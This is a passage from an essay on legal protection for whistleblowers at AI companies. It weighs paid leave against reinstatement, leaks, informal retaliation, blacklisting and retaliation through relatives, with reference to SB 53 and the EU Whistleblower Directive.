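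Early reinstatement causes more resentment. When California adopted a similar rule for its general labour laws in 2017, Goodwin's *CA Employer Retaliation Law Altered* (2017) objected that employers might have to work beside an employee for the many months a lawsuit takes. At an AI company, that employee might also have access to model weights. Paid leave would meet most of this objection, since it protects her income, shares and visa without returning her to the team. It is expensive if she loses the case, but a developer can bear the loss of a year's salary more easily than she can.

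Companies also fear that protection will shield employees who leak secrets. A safe harbour limited to public authorities would not cover an employee who sends the same logs to a newspaper or a rival. The difficult case is an employee who reports a fault to the attorney general on Monday and leaks an unrelated product plan on Tuesday. The company may dismiss him for the leak if it can show that it dismisses others who leak such plans. It should lose if it tolerates leaks that flatter the company and punishes only his.

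### Harm that the law does not reach

Much of what happens to unpopular employees never becomes a legal case. The evaluator keeps her job, but her manager stops inviting her to launch meetings, and her next project is a tool that few people use. Two years later a colleague with a similar record gets the promotion, and the committee can give good reasons for its choice. The law forbids some of this if she can link it to her report, but each incident is too small to sue over, and after two years the link is hard to show.

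The federal bill bans blacklisting and covers harm after the job ends. That would help an employee whose former manager put a warning about her in writing. But in a field with a handful of leading employers, the manager is more likely to hesitate on the phone when another company asks what she was like to work with, and she would never learn why that company stopped replying.

A developer can also retaliate against an employee's relatives. LawAI notes that SB 53, unlike the EU's Whistleblower Directive, doesn't protect family members, although many couples in the San Francisco Bay Area both work in AI. If the evaluator's husband works for the same developer, the company could decline to renew his contract instead of punishing her. A legislature could extend the law to relatives, but it couldn't do much to stop a couple from privately deciding that reporting isn't worth the risk.
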